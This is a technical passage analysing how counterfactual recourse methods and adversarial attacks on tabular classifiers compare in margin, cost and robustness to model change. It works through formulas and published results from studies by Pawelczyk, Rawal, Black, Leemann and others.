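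No distance exceeded its bound on any dataset. For logistic regression, this mostly confirms that the code matches the algebra, since the score is linear and the proof already covers that case. The neural networks are a more meaningful test because their bounds rely on a linear approximation. But Pawelczyk and colleagues do not list the values of λ and c they used, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. They report a fairly small gap between distances and bounds on German Credit and a larger one on COMPAS and Adult. They attribute the looser bounds on Adult to its steeper gradients.

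Their rank correlations are more informative. For each applicant, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are reversed. The table gives the averages over applicants.

| Dataset and model | SCFE and C&W | SCFE and DeepFool | SCFE and NAE | C-CHVAE and NAE |
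|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

On COMPAS and Adult, SCFE's correlations with the gradient-based attacks, C&W and DeepFool, range from 0.88 to 0.97, and on German Credit they reach 0.98. SCFE is closer to these two attacks than to NAE in every row. C-CHVAE correlates at 0.90 or more with NAE but only at 0.52 to 0.86 with C&W and DeepFool. So how a method searches predicts its answer better than whether its designers meant it for recourse or attack. But C-CHVAE and NAE agree partly because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both the same autoencoder.

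The correlations for logistic regression are lower than the theory predicts. If the score is linear and every method moves along w, the orderings should be identical, giving a correlation of 1, but the measured values are between 0.88 and 0.95. Curvature cannot explain this, since a logistic regression's score has none. On COMPAS and German Credit, the correlations are also higher for the neural networks than for logistic regression.

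The optimiser is a likelier cause. The closed form describes the minimum of the SCFE objective, but Pawelczyk and colleagues searched for that minimum with Adam, which rescales the slope of each feature separately. In the two-feature example, if Adam starts at (0, 0) and λ is tiny, it takes almost equal steps in both features, although their slopes are 3 and 4, and reaches the boundary near (0.71, 0.71). The distance penalty then moves the point towards (0.6, 0.8), but only slowly. C&W also restricts every feature to between 0 and 1, a limit that is missing from its closed form.

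### What the correlations leave out

A high rank correlation means that two methods change the same features most. It does not measure the size of the change, because multiplying a change by any positive number does not reorder its features. In the example, SCFE with s = 0 and SCFE with s = 2 have a rank correlation of 1, although the first stops on the boundary and the second at a logit of 2. Two methods could therefore correlate perfectly in this study and still differ in margin, and so in how well their recourse stays valid when the model changes.

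Rank correlation also does not measure how a method divides the change between features. The smallest change is (0, 1.25) under L1 and (0.6, 0.8) under L2. Both rank x₂ ahead of x₁, so the correlation is 1, but an applicant would have to change only x₂ under L1 and both features under L2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' second measure, which takes length into account, is the share of applicants for whom two methods' answers differ by less than a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. The difference is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of features, which is a typical difference per feature when every feature runs from 0 to 1. At the tighter thresholds, SCFE matched C&W and DeepFool more often than it matched NAE for logistic regression on COMPAS and Adult.

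Two points that count as a match can still differ in margin. In a model with 20 features and a gradient of length 5, points that match at the 0.05 threshold can be up to 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22 apart, so their logit scores can differ by about 1.1. One applicant could be on the boundary, with an approval probability of 50%, and the other at 75%.

### Beyond the linear L2 case

The closed forms assume that both methods use the same distance measure and can change the same features. Real recourse often breaks both assumptions. Wachter and colleagues recommended a scaled L1 distance, and a lender would not advise anyone to change their age. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that fixed features are easy to handle by taking slopes only for the features that can change, but the attack would need the same restriction for the answers to match. If x₁ is fixed, SCFE with s = 0 lands near (0, 1.25), which is 0.75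 away from the point where an unrestricted C&W or DeepFool attack crosses the boundary.

The study did not include DiCE or PGD, so its results may not apply to them. PGD's sign function moves every feature by the same amount, so its path follows the gradient only when all the slopes are equally steep. DiCE's diversity term pushes its counterfactuals apart, so at most one of them can be the nearest point.

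*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses this overlap to train models, and cites Pawelczyk and colleagues among its reasons for reusing counterfactuals as adversarial examples. During training, the method runs a counterfactual search, saves the intermediate point with the largest change that still counts as a small perturbation, and trains the model on it as an adversarial example. Adversarial training therefore needs almost no extra computation. The paper reports that this training makes models more robust to attacks and their counterfactuals more plausible. It distinguishes the two families by the size of the change rather than by Freiesleben's test of misclassification, so a single search can produce an adversarial example early on and a counterfactual at the end.

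## Why a change that stops at the boundary is easily undone

A counterfactual on the decision boundary has no margin, so a slight change to the model or a slight shortfall by the applicant can undo it. The lowest-cost change ends on the boundary, but a higher-cost change is not always more robust, because the extra cost does not always add margin.

### The theorem on cost and invalidation

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved a version of this argument. They compared two recourses for the same applicant and split the cost of each into two parts, q + l. Here q is the distance from the applicant to the boundary, and l is the distance from the boundary to the counterfactual, which is the margin. Retraining then moves the boundary by a random amount. The proof has four steps:

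1. Suppose the first recourse costs no more than the second on average, so E[q₁ + l₁] ≤ E[q₂ + l₂].
2. Assume that both cost the same on average up to the boundary, so E[q₁] = E[q₂]. Subtracting this leaves E[l₁] ≤ E[l₂].
3. Assume that the boundary's movement averages zero. The first recourse then also has the smaller or equal average margin under the new model.
4. Assume that the chance of approval rises with the margin under the new model. The first recourse is then at least as likely to fail.

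The theorem depends mostly on the second step. If both routes cost the same up to the boundary, any extra cost is margin by definition, and the theorem amounts to the claim that more margin is safer.

Two routes for the same applicant often differ in cost. In the two-feature model used earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 with the applicant at (0, 0), the shortest route to the boundary has an L2 cost of 1.00. An applicant who can change only x₁ reaches the boundary at (1.67, 0), at a cost of 1.67. This is more than the 1.40 cost for an unrestricted applicant under SCFE with s = 2, and it leaves her with no margin.

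The two margins can keep their order even without the assumption that the boundary's movement averages zero. If the lender becomes stricter by the same amount at both points, more recourse fails, but both margins shrink equally. The order can change when retraining alters the weight of one feature, such as the number of pets in the loan model, because the boundary then moves further in some places than in others.

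The theorem also compares the chance of failure at each method's average margin, which can differ from the method's average chance of failure. Suppose one method always leaves a margin of 1, another leaves 0 or 3 equally often, and the boundary is equally likely to move by 0.5 in either direction. The second method has the higher average margin, 1.5, but its recourse fails a quarter of the time, while the first method's never fails.

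For linear models, Rawal and colleagues also calculated how much recourse fails. If the new boundary is parallel to the old one and a distance δ further from the applicants, the share that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance past the boundary. With an average of 0.2, a shift of 0.1 invalidates 39% of recourses. The formula assumes that the search has a constant chance of ending at each step, so that most counterfactuals land close to the boundary and a few land far beyond it. Rawal and colleagues justify this by noting that each step of the search depends only on the current point, but that does not make the chance of stopping constant. SCFE with s = 1 would place every applicant in the two-feature model exactly 0.2 past the boundary. A shift of 0.1 would then invalidate nobody's recourse, and a shift of 0.21 would invalidate everybody's.

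### Small errors in carrying out recourse

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) models an applicant's errors in carrying out recourse as normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, added independently to each feature of the counterfactual.

In a linear model, this noise changes the logit score by an amount that is also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The recourse fails if the noise pushes the score below 0. SCFE with λ close to 0 lands at a score of s, so its invalidation rate is

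1 − Φ( s / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At s = 0 the rate is 50% for any σ, because half of all errors, however small, fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The ratio s/‖w‖ is the distance past the boundary, so what matters is how many standard deviations of error that distance covers.

Solving for s gives a rule for choosing the target when the applicant will accept a failure rate of r:

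s = σ‖w‖ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

In the two-feature model, ‖w‖ is 5. With σ = 0.1, a failure rate of 5% requires s = 0.82 and raises the L2 cost from 1.00 to 1.16. A rate of 1% requires s = 1.16 and raises the cost to 1.23. Reducing the failure rate from 50% to 5% therefore adds 0.16 to the cost, and reducing it from 5% to 1% adds another 0.07.

These figures assume that the applicant moves along the gradient. If she moves in another direction, the cost for a given failure rate is multiplied by 1/ω, where ω is the cosine of the angle between her change and the gradient. If she can change only x₂, ω is 0.8, and the cost for a 5% failure rate is 1.46, which is 25% more than along the gradient.

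PROBE (Probabilistically Robust Recourse) adds this calculation to the search. Its objective is the SCFE objective plus a penalty that applies when the estimated failure rate exceeds r. For a neural network, PROBE treats the model as linear around the current point and uses the gradient there in place of w.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE on Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, set σ to 0.1 and tried 10,000 random errors on each counterfactual. Across logistic regressions and small neural networks, recourse from Wachter and colleagues' method failed 43% to 50% of the time, close to the 50% given by the formula at the boundary. With r set to 35%, PROBE's average failure rates were 24% to 35%, and its L1 costs were 1.2 to 4.8 times as high.

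Their results also show that a higher cost can bring little extra robustness. On the Adult neural network, Growing Spheres, which looks for counterfactuals by random search, had an average L1 cost of 2.99, and its recourse failed 48% of the time. The method of Wachter and colleagues had an average cost of only 0.30, and its recourse failed 50% of the time. PROBE had a lower average cost than Growing Spheres, at 1.43, and was more robust, with recourse that failed 35% of the time.

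### Noise in the model's weights

A similar formula covers changes to the model. Suppose retraining adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ to each weight and to the bias, the constant term b. Write ε for the noise in the weights and e for the noise in the bias. The new score of the counterfactual is

(w + ε)·x′ + b + e = f(x′) + ε·x′ + e

The model multiplies the noise in each weight by the value of that feature, so the terms ε·x′ and e together have a variance of τ²(‖x′‖² + 1). The probability that the new score is above 0 is therefore

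validity after model change = Φ( f(x′) / (τ√(1 + ‖x′‖²)) )

The 1 comes from the bias, which behaves like the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) treat the bias the same way in *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity*.

The table applies both formulas to the landing points from the two-feature model. It uses σ = 0.1 for the applicant's errors and τ = 0.5 for changes to the model. This τ is 10% to 17% of the size of each weight and the bias. SCFE's λ is close to 0, and C&W's c is large enough for the method to reach the boundary.

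| Method and settings | Logit | L2 cost | Still valid after errors in execution | Still valid after model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE, s = 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| SCFE, s = 0, only x₁ can change | 0 | 1.67 | 50% | 50% |
| DeepFool, η = 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 58% | 56% |
| PGD, stopped once the decision flips | 0.6 | 1.13 | 88% | 79% |
| DiCE's hinge | 1 | 1.20 | 98% | 90% |
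| SCFE, s = 2 | 2 | 1.40 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.1 | 2 | 1.41 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| SCFE, s = 2, only x₁ can change | 2 | 2.33 | over 99.9% | 94% |

Recourse from PGD is far more likely to stay valid after the model changes than recourse from SCFE with s = 0, but only because PGD's margin is larger. SCFE with s = 2 does just as well as PGD, and C&W, which is also an attack, does no better than SCFE with s = 0.

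The two rows in which only x₁ can change show that a higher cost doesn't guarantee a larger margin or a better chance of survival. At a logit of 0, the applicant's recourse has a cost of 1.67 but only a 50% chance of surviving. At a logit of 2, it has the highest cost in the table, but it is less likely to survive than two lower-cost recourses with the same logit, because her x₁ of 2.33 multiplies the noise in that feature's weight.

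Both formulas compare a distance with the size of the noise. For errors in execution, this distance runs from the counterfactual to the nearest rejected point. For model change, it is f(x′)/√(1 + ‖x′‖²), the L2 distance from the current weights and bias to the nearest weights and bias that would put the counterfactual on the boundary. Both distances are 0 for a counterfactual on the current boundary, so making the noise smaller does not help.

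The weight formula is sensitive to how the features are coded. In the loan model, salary is in thousands of euros, so noise of 0.5 in its weight can move a score by about 15. An applicant who earns €29,500 and has one pet has a margin of 0.5, but the formula gives her only a 51% chance. If salary were measured as the difference from the average applicant's salary, the same noise would change scores much less. The formula is more useful when the features are centred and on similar scales.

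Real retraining also need not produce independent or normally distributed changes. Bui and colleagues assume only that the average of the future weights and their covariance, which describes how they vary together, are roughly known. They then calculate the lowest possible probability that the recourse stays valid. If the average and covariance are known exactly, their bound for a single counterfactual reduces to a standard inequality, the one-sided Chebyshev bound:

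validity ≥ f(x′)² / ( f(x′)² + τ²(1 + ‖x′‖²) )

This applies when f(x′) is positive and the noise has the same variances as before. The guarantee is 62% for DiCE's hinge, compared with 90% under normal noise, and 84% for SCFE with s = 2, compared with 99%. At the boundary, it is zero. One correction that Bui and colleagues propose moves a counterfactual along the average weights until its score reaches a chosen margin. SCFE does the same when its target is above 0.

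Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, limit how far the model's weights can move and find the recourse with the lowest "price", meaning its loss under the worst model within that limit plus its weighted cost. If the limit is an L1 distance, the worst change moves only the weight of the feature with the largest value. Kyaw and colleagues state their result for every L^p distance with finite p, but their proof relies on this one-weight change, which is the worst case only for L1. Under L2, for example, the worst change moves each weight in proportion to its feature's value.

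Kyaw and colleagues' L1 results still help separate the cost of robustness from the cost of an inefficient search. On a logistic regression for German Credit, with a limit of 0.1 and a cost weight of 0.1, their method's average price was 0.68, compared with 0.83 for ROAR, an earlier gradient-based method for robust recourse. For linear models, they also found that earlier methods either did not reach high validity or reached it only at a substantially higher cost, so some of the cost to applicants under those methods added no protection.

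### More than one boundary

In a linear model, an applicant who keeps moving along the gradient gains more margin. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that this does not always hold in neural networks, where moving away from one part of the boundary can bring the applicant closer to another.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let x be how much an applicant already borrows elsewhere, in thousands of euros, and suppose the lender wants some credit history but not too much debt:

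f(x) = x − 1 − 2 · max(0, x − 2)

The max term is a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many neural networks are built from ReLUs. The score rises from −1 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, then falls back to 0 at x = 3. An applicant who starts at 0 and moves to 1.5 has a margin of 0.5. If she moves to 2.9 instead, she goes almost twice as far but has a margin of only 0.1.

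Black and colleagues prove a more general statement for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. Suppose that, for each of two pieces H₁ and H₂, the closest point to x on the plane containing the piece lies on the piece itself. Then there is another point that is at least as far from H₁ as x is, but lies on H₂.

The proof constructs this point by moving x a tiny distance directly away from H₁ and then straight to H₂. If the two pieces are at right angles, the second move is parallel to H₁, so the distance to H₁ does not change. The proof in the appendix assumes right angles, but the theorem in the main text does not mention them. At other angles, the first move may have to be large, and it gets larger as the pieces get closer to parallel. The point may then end up where the argument no longer applies.

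Black and colleagues add that if no such point exists, the two pieces must be the same boundary. They conclude that cost reliably indicates distance from the boundary only in linear models. The route restricted to x₁ shows that even in a linear model, cost is reliable only when the recourses being compared move in the same direction.

The theorem proves that a high-cost but fragile point exists, but a search won't necessarily return one. A gradient search that stops soon after the decision flips may never get near a second boundary. Black and colleagues retrained networks to test how often the problem occurs in practice.

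### Confidence and smoothness

Black and colleagues propose judging a counterfactual by the model's confidence and its local Lipschitz constant K. Confidence is the approval probability that the model assigns to the counterfactual. K is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change within a chosen neighbourhood around the counterfactual.

Cost is measured from the applicant's starting point, so it contains no information about what lies beyond the counterfactual. Confidence and the Lipschitz constant do. If the logit is f(x′) and cannot fall by more than K per unit of distance, the model approves every point closer to x′ than

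f(x′) / K

as long as the limit K applies throughout that region. This holds however many boundaries there are and whichever is nearest. In the borrowing example, K is 1, so the guaranteed distance is 1 at x = 2 but only 0.1 at x = 2.9. A high logit alone would not be enough, because a steep model could lose it within a short distance.

That explains why the two properties help against errors in execution, but a model change needs a further argument. Black and colleagues consider a network whose last layer is retrained while the others stay fixed. Its score is w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of the earlier layers. They look at the gradient of the approval probability, averaged over a neighbourhood of x, and prove that its change is at most

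K · ( σ′ · ‖w − λw′‖ + C ), with C = ½(‖w‖ + ½Δ)

w′ is the new set of last-layer weights, Δ is the maximum distance between w′ and w, and K is the Lipschitz constant of h. σ′ is the slope of the function that turns logits into probabilities, which is 0.25 at the boundary and falls to about 0.10 at a logit of 2. λ is the ratio of the new slope to the old one. The gradient carries information about nearby boundaries, so Black and colleagues take a small bound as a sign that those boundaries will stay roughly where they are.

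This bound gives a much stronger reason to seek a small K than to seek high confidence. K multiplies the whole expression, so halving K halves the bound. Confidence affects only the first term in the brackets, which never exceeds C, so even perfect confidence can at most halve the bound. The bound is also loose, since C is still ½‖w‖ when the weights do not change. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only changes to the last layer and does not directly limit how much recourse fails.

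The weight-noise formula gives a more direct reason to use both properties. If only the last layer and its bias receive noise, the earlier derivation still works with h(x′) in place of x′:

validity after model change = Φ( f(x′) / (τ√(1 + ‖h(x′)‖²)) )

Higher confidence raises the numerator. A small Lipschitz constant K helps keep the denominator small, because ‖h(x′)‖ is at most ‖h(0)‖ + K‖x′‖ if K applies along the straight line from 0 to x′. Cost does not appear in the formula.

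Confidence is easier to compare within one model than between models. Doubling every weight and the bias of a linear model doubles its logits and makes it look more confident, but the boundary doesn't move, so an applicant who makes a small error is no safer.

### Stable Neighbor Search

Black and colleagues built Stable Neighbor Search (SNS) from these ideas. It starts from a counterfactual that another method has found and looks for a better one within a fixed radius. Its original objective was to maximise the approval probability minus the local Lipschitz constant, while keeping the decision favourable. The neighbourhood for the Lipschitz constant is the straight line from the zero vector to the candidate point.

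Optimising that objective directly would require second derivatives of the network, which are expensive to compute. Black and colleagues therefore simplified it in three steps. They replaced the full gradient with the slope along the line, and then replaced the search for a gentle slope with a search for a large area under the probability curve. Finally, they dropped the separate confidence term, arguing that the area already rewards confidence. The result is

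maximise ∫₀¹ σ(f(t·x′)) dt

where σ turns a logit into a probability and t runs along the line from 0 to 1. In practice, SNS adds up the probabilities at ten points on the line.

In the two-feature model, SNS only increases the margin. Starting from (0.6, 0.8) with a radius of 0.4, it moves along the gradient to the point that SCFE reaches with s = 2, so it gives the same protection at the same cost.

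The borrowing example shows a weakness in the last simplification. The integral is the average approval probability between 0 and x′, and it keeps growing as long as the probability at x′ is above that average. With a large enough radius, SNS would go past the best point, x = 2, and stop at about 2.83, where the logit is only 0.17. If the objective still included the separate confidence term, the search would stop at 2. A smaller radius can also prevent the overshoot. For example, SNS stops at 2 when it starts from x = 1 with a radius of 1. In the retraining experiments by Black and colleagues, SNS still made recourse much more stable than the searches that supplied its starting points did.

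SNS measures stability using one model, while *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures confidence across an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The user sets a minimum for the ensemble's average probability of the desired outcome, and can change it without retraining the counterfactual generator. The average can meet this minimum even if one of the models rejects the applicant.

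*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) instead maximises the lowest score that any of several competing models gives the counterfactual, within a fixed cost budget. The method alternates between finding a good counterfactual for a weighted mix of the models and giving more weight to the models that score it worst. In the experiments, larger budgets generally raised validity, but requiring approval from more diverse models could lower it substantially. Sometimes no budget is large enough to win every model's approval, for example when one model approves only loans of €1,000 to €3,000 and an equally accurate model approves only loans of €4,000 to €6,000.

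## A direct comparison judged by simulated experts

If margin is what protects recourse, where a method's search stops should matter much more than whether the method was built for recourse or for attack. Leemann and colleagues compared three recourse methods (SCFE, DiCE and AR) with three attacks (C&W, PGD and DeepFool) on real data, checking whether a simulated panel of experts agreed with the model's new decision on each counterfactual. DiCE, a recourse method, and PGD, an attack, usually did best.

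Leemann and colleagues published the comparison in 2024 in the proceedings of the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Their paper does not link to any code, and no replication seems to have followed, so a few details that could affect the ranking remain unclear.

### How the panel reaches a verdict

Real experts cannot label thousands of hypothetical applicants, so Leemann and colleagues built a panel from data:

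1. They set aside part of the training data, with its recorded outcomes, for the panel.
2. To judge a person, the panel finds the five most similar people in that part and takes a majority vote of their outcomes. This is a five-nearest-neighbour classifier.
3. The panel labels everyone in the rest of the training data.
4. A neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units learns to predict the panel's labels.

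The network then serves as the lender's model, and the panel supplies the true labels. The network takes every feature as input, but the panel uses only those that Leemann and colleagues judged plausible and important for the decision.

| Dataset | Outcome | Features the network sees | Features the panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission | First-year grades above the median | 4 | 2 |
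| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 19 | 5 |
| HELOC (home equity lines of credit) | At least 90 days behind on payments within two years | 22 | 9 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 5 | 3 |

On German Credit, the panel votes using only account status, credit history, length of employment, housing and number of credits. Like the pets in the loan example, the other 14 features don't affect the vote, though the network may have learned to use them. A counterfactual that changes only those features therefore leaves the panel's vote unchanged.

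That usually means a rejection, but the network sometimes rejects an applicant whom the panel would have approved from the start. In that case, any change that flips the network's decision and keeps the panel's approval counts as non-adversarial, however small it is.

For COMPAS, the panel's three features are age, number of prior offences and "two_year_recid", which is odd because the last looks like the outcome itself. Either the list contains a mistake or the network predicted something else, such as the risk score that the COMPAS software gives each defendant.

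### Six methods, one set of settings

Leemann and colleagues give one set of settings for all four datasets. The learning rate in the table controls how far an optimiser moves at each step.

| Method | Search | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| SCFE | Adam, 100 steps, learning rate 0.1 | λ = 0.1, no search over λ |
| DiCE | RMSProp (an optimiser similar to Adam), 100 steps, learning rate 0.1 | Two counterfactuals, one picked at random |
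| AR | Integer programming | Original defaults, with a squared cost |
| C&W | Gradient descent, 1,000 steps, learning rate 0.01 | c = 1 |
| DeepFool | Up to 50 steps | 2% overshoot |
| PGD | 10 steps of 0.1 | Radius 2, distance weight 0.1 |

They standardised the continuous features, so one unit is one standard deviation. They do not list SCFE's target score, but it was probably s = 0, which they describe as the value that gives a probability of 50%. They give no value for κ, which controls C&W's margin.

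AR is one of two methods that don't fit the experiment well, because its solver needs a linear model and the paper does not explain how AR handled a neural network. If AR used a linear approximation, some of its recommendations may not have crossed the network's actual decision boundary.

Leemann and colleagues write C&W's objective with every feature limited to between 0 and 1, which suits pixels but not standardised features, which are negative for below-average values. If their code kept this limit, C&W would have had to raise every below-average value at least to the average, whether or not that helped the applicant. This would have increased the cost and could have increased or decreased the margin.

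### Up to five retries

An applicant whom the panel turns down can try again. Leemann and colleagues imagine someone who followed the advice to save more, failed, and then saves a bit more before reapplying. They lengthen the whole change by 10% at each retry, so after r retries the applicant is at

x′ᵣ = x + 1.1ʳ · δ

where δ is the original change. Five retries make the change 61% longer.

The two-feature model from earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 with the applicant at (0, 0), shows whom this helps. Suppose the experts use the model's weights but are stricter, approving only applicants with a logit above 1.5.

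| Method and settings | First logit | Retries needed | L2 cost at first | L2 cost when the experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE, s = 0, λ → 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| DeepFool, η = 0.02 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| DiCE's hinge | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Without retries, only PGD succeeds. After three retries, every method does, and the range of costs narrows from 1.00 to 1.41 down to 1.32 to 1.41. Retries help most where the search stopped at the boundary, because they add the margin that the search left out. The share of successes before any retries therefore depends more on where each method stops, while the share after five retries depends more on whether the method moved the applicant in a useful direction.

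Retries can also repair recourse that the model itself rejects. In the loan example, C&W with c = 1 leaves the applicant at a logit of −0.375, and five retries bring her to just above 0. SCFE with λ = 0.1 leaves her at −0.07, so one retry is enough to bring her above 0.

Non-adversarial recourse has to change the model's decision as well as agree with the panel, so a point that stops short of the boundary fails regardless of the panel's view. Leemann and colleagues do not report base validity separately, so a low share for SCFE could mean either that the panel disagreed with the network or that the search did not reach the boundary.

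### The ranking

Leemann and colleagues plot the non-adversarial shares in a figure for each method, dataset and number of retries, and do the same for costs. They print no percentages, so only their verbal summary is available for comparison:

- DiCE and PGD usually had the highest non-adversarial share.
- C&W and DeepFool often had a higher share than SCFE.
- SCFE and AR usually had lower average costs than the attacks.

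On COMPAS, every counterfactual C&W found was non-adversarial without any retries. Leemann and colleagues conclude that C&W was not an effective attack there and behaved more like a recourse method.

A perfect score is surprising for a search designed to stop at the boundary. Perhaps the network and the panel had nearly the same boundary on COMPAS, where the panel sees three of the five features. Or C&W may have gone well past the boundary, because c was too large or because of the limit of 0 to 1. The margins would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report them.

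More generally, Leemann and colleagues conclude that attacks do not reliably produce adversarial examples on tabular data and could serve as recourse methods. This agrees with Freiesleben's view that the same objective goes wrong less often on tabular data than on images, although the experiment did not include images.

### Whether cost explains the ranking

In the caption to their main figure, Leemann and colleagues write that recourse methods are less robust than attacks because recourse methods "strictly optimize for the lowest costs". In the main text, they claim only that classical recourse methods may be too sensitive to cost.

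The caption's explanation fits AR and SCFE. AR returns the lowest-cost option on its grid, and SCFE with a target of 0 searches for a point on the boundary. *TABCF* (2024), which proposes another recourse method, also says the search of Wachter and colleagues tends to stop very close to the boundary. But DiCE, also a recourse method, had one of the two highest shares.

C&W and DeepFool are also a problem for the explanation. They too try to keep the change small, yet they often did better than SCFE. If minimising the change were enough to make recourse fragile, both should have done about as badly as SCFE.

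The settings could account for some of that gap. In the two-feature example, SCFE with λ fixed at 0.1 stops at a logit of −0.02, and DeepFool stops at a logit of 0.1. The difference is small, but the model approves the applicant only with DeepFool's change.

#### Why DiCE goes further

Mothilal and colleagues gave DiCE a hinge loss with a target logit of 1 rather than 0. That alone might explain why DiCE did better than SCFE, but it is unclear whether Leemann and colleagues kept the hinge loss.

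They say they followed the original papers' implementations, which suggests that they did. But they also describe DiCE as the SCFE objective with an added term for diversity, and the SCFE objective uses a squared gap. Their list of settings mentions only a "proximity and diversity loss", and they say they adapted every method's loss to fit the common objective. Without the code, it's unclear whether their version of DiCE used a squared gap.

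The answer affects how to interpret DiCE's result. With the hinge, DiCE is a recourse method that deliberately adds margin, and its success supports the view that margin matters. With a squared gap and a target of 0, the diversity term would do little to add margin. In the two-feature model, it would move the two counterfactuals apart along the boundary, where they can differ without a score penalty. Both would require larger changes than the nearest point but would not be much safer.

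DiCE's counterfactuals could still have ended up past the boundary because Mothilal and colleagues start each one at a random point. A search that begins deep in the approved region and stops after 100 steps might not have come all the way back to the boundary.

#### What DiCE and PGD cost elsewhere

A later benchmark in *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides the cost figures missing from the six-method comparison. It tests the paper's own search method against nine earlier ones on four tabular datasets, including HELOC and COMPAS. For some applicants, an exact solver also proved what the lowest possible cost was. The benchmark ran DiCE as published and the method of Wachter and colleagues with ten restarts and a search over its weight.

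They also added a search over PGD's radius because, as they point out, PGD alone does not minimize the size of the change. The search repeatedly halves the gap between a radius that is too small to flip the decision and one that is large enough.

The table shows L1 costs for the 158 HELOC cases and 313 COMPAS cases with a proven minimum. Failures count as misses in the shares but are excluded from the medians.

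| Method | HELOC: within 5% of the minimum | HELOC: median cost, as a multiple of the minimum | COMPAS: within 5% of the minimum | COMPAS: median cost, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE | 46% | 1.06 | 86% | 1.00 |
| DiCE | 1% | 1.52 | 15% | 1.27 |
| PGD with a radius search | 61% | 1.00 | 3% | 1.51 |

DiCE does not strictly minimise cost. Its median cost was 52% above the minimum on HELOC and 27% above it on COMPAS, whereas SCFE's was at or near the minimum on both. PGD had the lowest median of the three on HELOC and the highest on COMPAS, so an attack does not always have a higher cost than recourse.

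Pal and colleagues did not have a second judge assess any of these counterfactuals, so their results cannot confirm the ranking, but they do undermine the idea that each family has a typical cost. The solver also finished more often on easier cases, and the networks were larger than those of Leemann and colleagues, so the exact multiples may not carry over.

#### How far ten steps of PGD go

The version of PGD in the six-method comparison took ten steps of 0.1, even if the decision flipped after two, and had no radius search. If it started at the applicant's position and used the usual sign step, it could move each feature by up to one standard deviation. On German Credit, which has 19 features, that allows an L2 distance of up to √19, or about 4.4. An applicant who needed a change of only 0.5 could get one almost nine times as large.

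The distance term that Leemann and colleagues added to PGD may have limited how far some features moved, so 4.4 is an upper limit. But a change close to that size would also move all five features that the panel uses. The network learned from the panel's labels, so it probably learned the right direction for most of them. That would explain why the panel often approved the result.

A fairer comparison would give every method the same margin, for example by raising SCFE's target until its average logit matched PGD's, or have every method change the input by the same amount. The fixed settings compare SCFE at the boundary with PGD at some unknown distance beyond it, so they can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the margin. The results are still useful to somebody who plans to run those implementations unchanged. According to the paper's abstract, choices such as the model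 often matter more than whether the algorithm is for recourse or attack.

### What agreement with the panel measures

Leemann and colleagues tested PGD's recourse on a different kind of classifier, which was trained on other people's data and ignores many of the network's features. They did not retrain the network to test whether the recourse would still work, though the caption's word "robust" could suggest that it would.

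On German Credit, switching from the network to the panel is like setting the weights of 14 features to zero. This change is much more one-sided than the small random noise in the formulas for model change. A retrained network might still give those features weight if its training data kept the same patterns. In the loan example, the changed model accepted nine more pets as recourse, but the experts did not. The panel can therefore reject recourse that every retrained network would accept.

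Direction also matters more with a panel like this. In the two-feature model, SCFE with s = 2 stops at (0.84, 1.12) and ten steps of PGD stop at (1, 1). The model gives both points the same logit, 2. A panel that considers only x₁ and requires more than 0.9 accepts PGD's point and rejects SCFE's. One that considers only x₂ and requires more than 1.05 does the opposite.

PGD moves every feature, which helps here because the method doesn't depend on knowing which features the panel uses. A search that changes few features is riskier. For example, under an L1 distance, SCFE with s = 0 lands near (0, 1.25). A panel that looks only at x₁ would reject that point after any number of retries, because lengthening the change never moves x₁.

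A five-nearest-neighbour panel also tends to favour large changes, because it classifies any point, even one that no real person could reach. Suppose the panel uses only income, and the five highest earners in its data all repaid their loans. It will approve an applicant with ten times their income, because those five people are still the nearest. A real loan officer might find the application suspicious. PGD and repeated retries are the most likely to benefit from this tendency.

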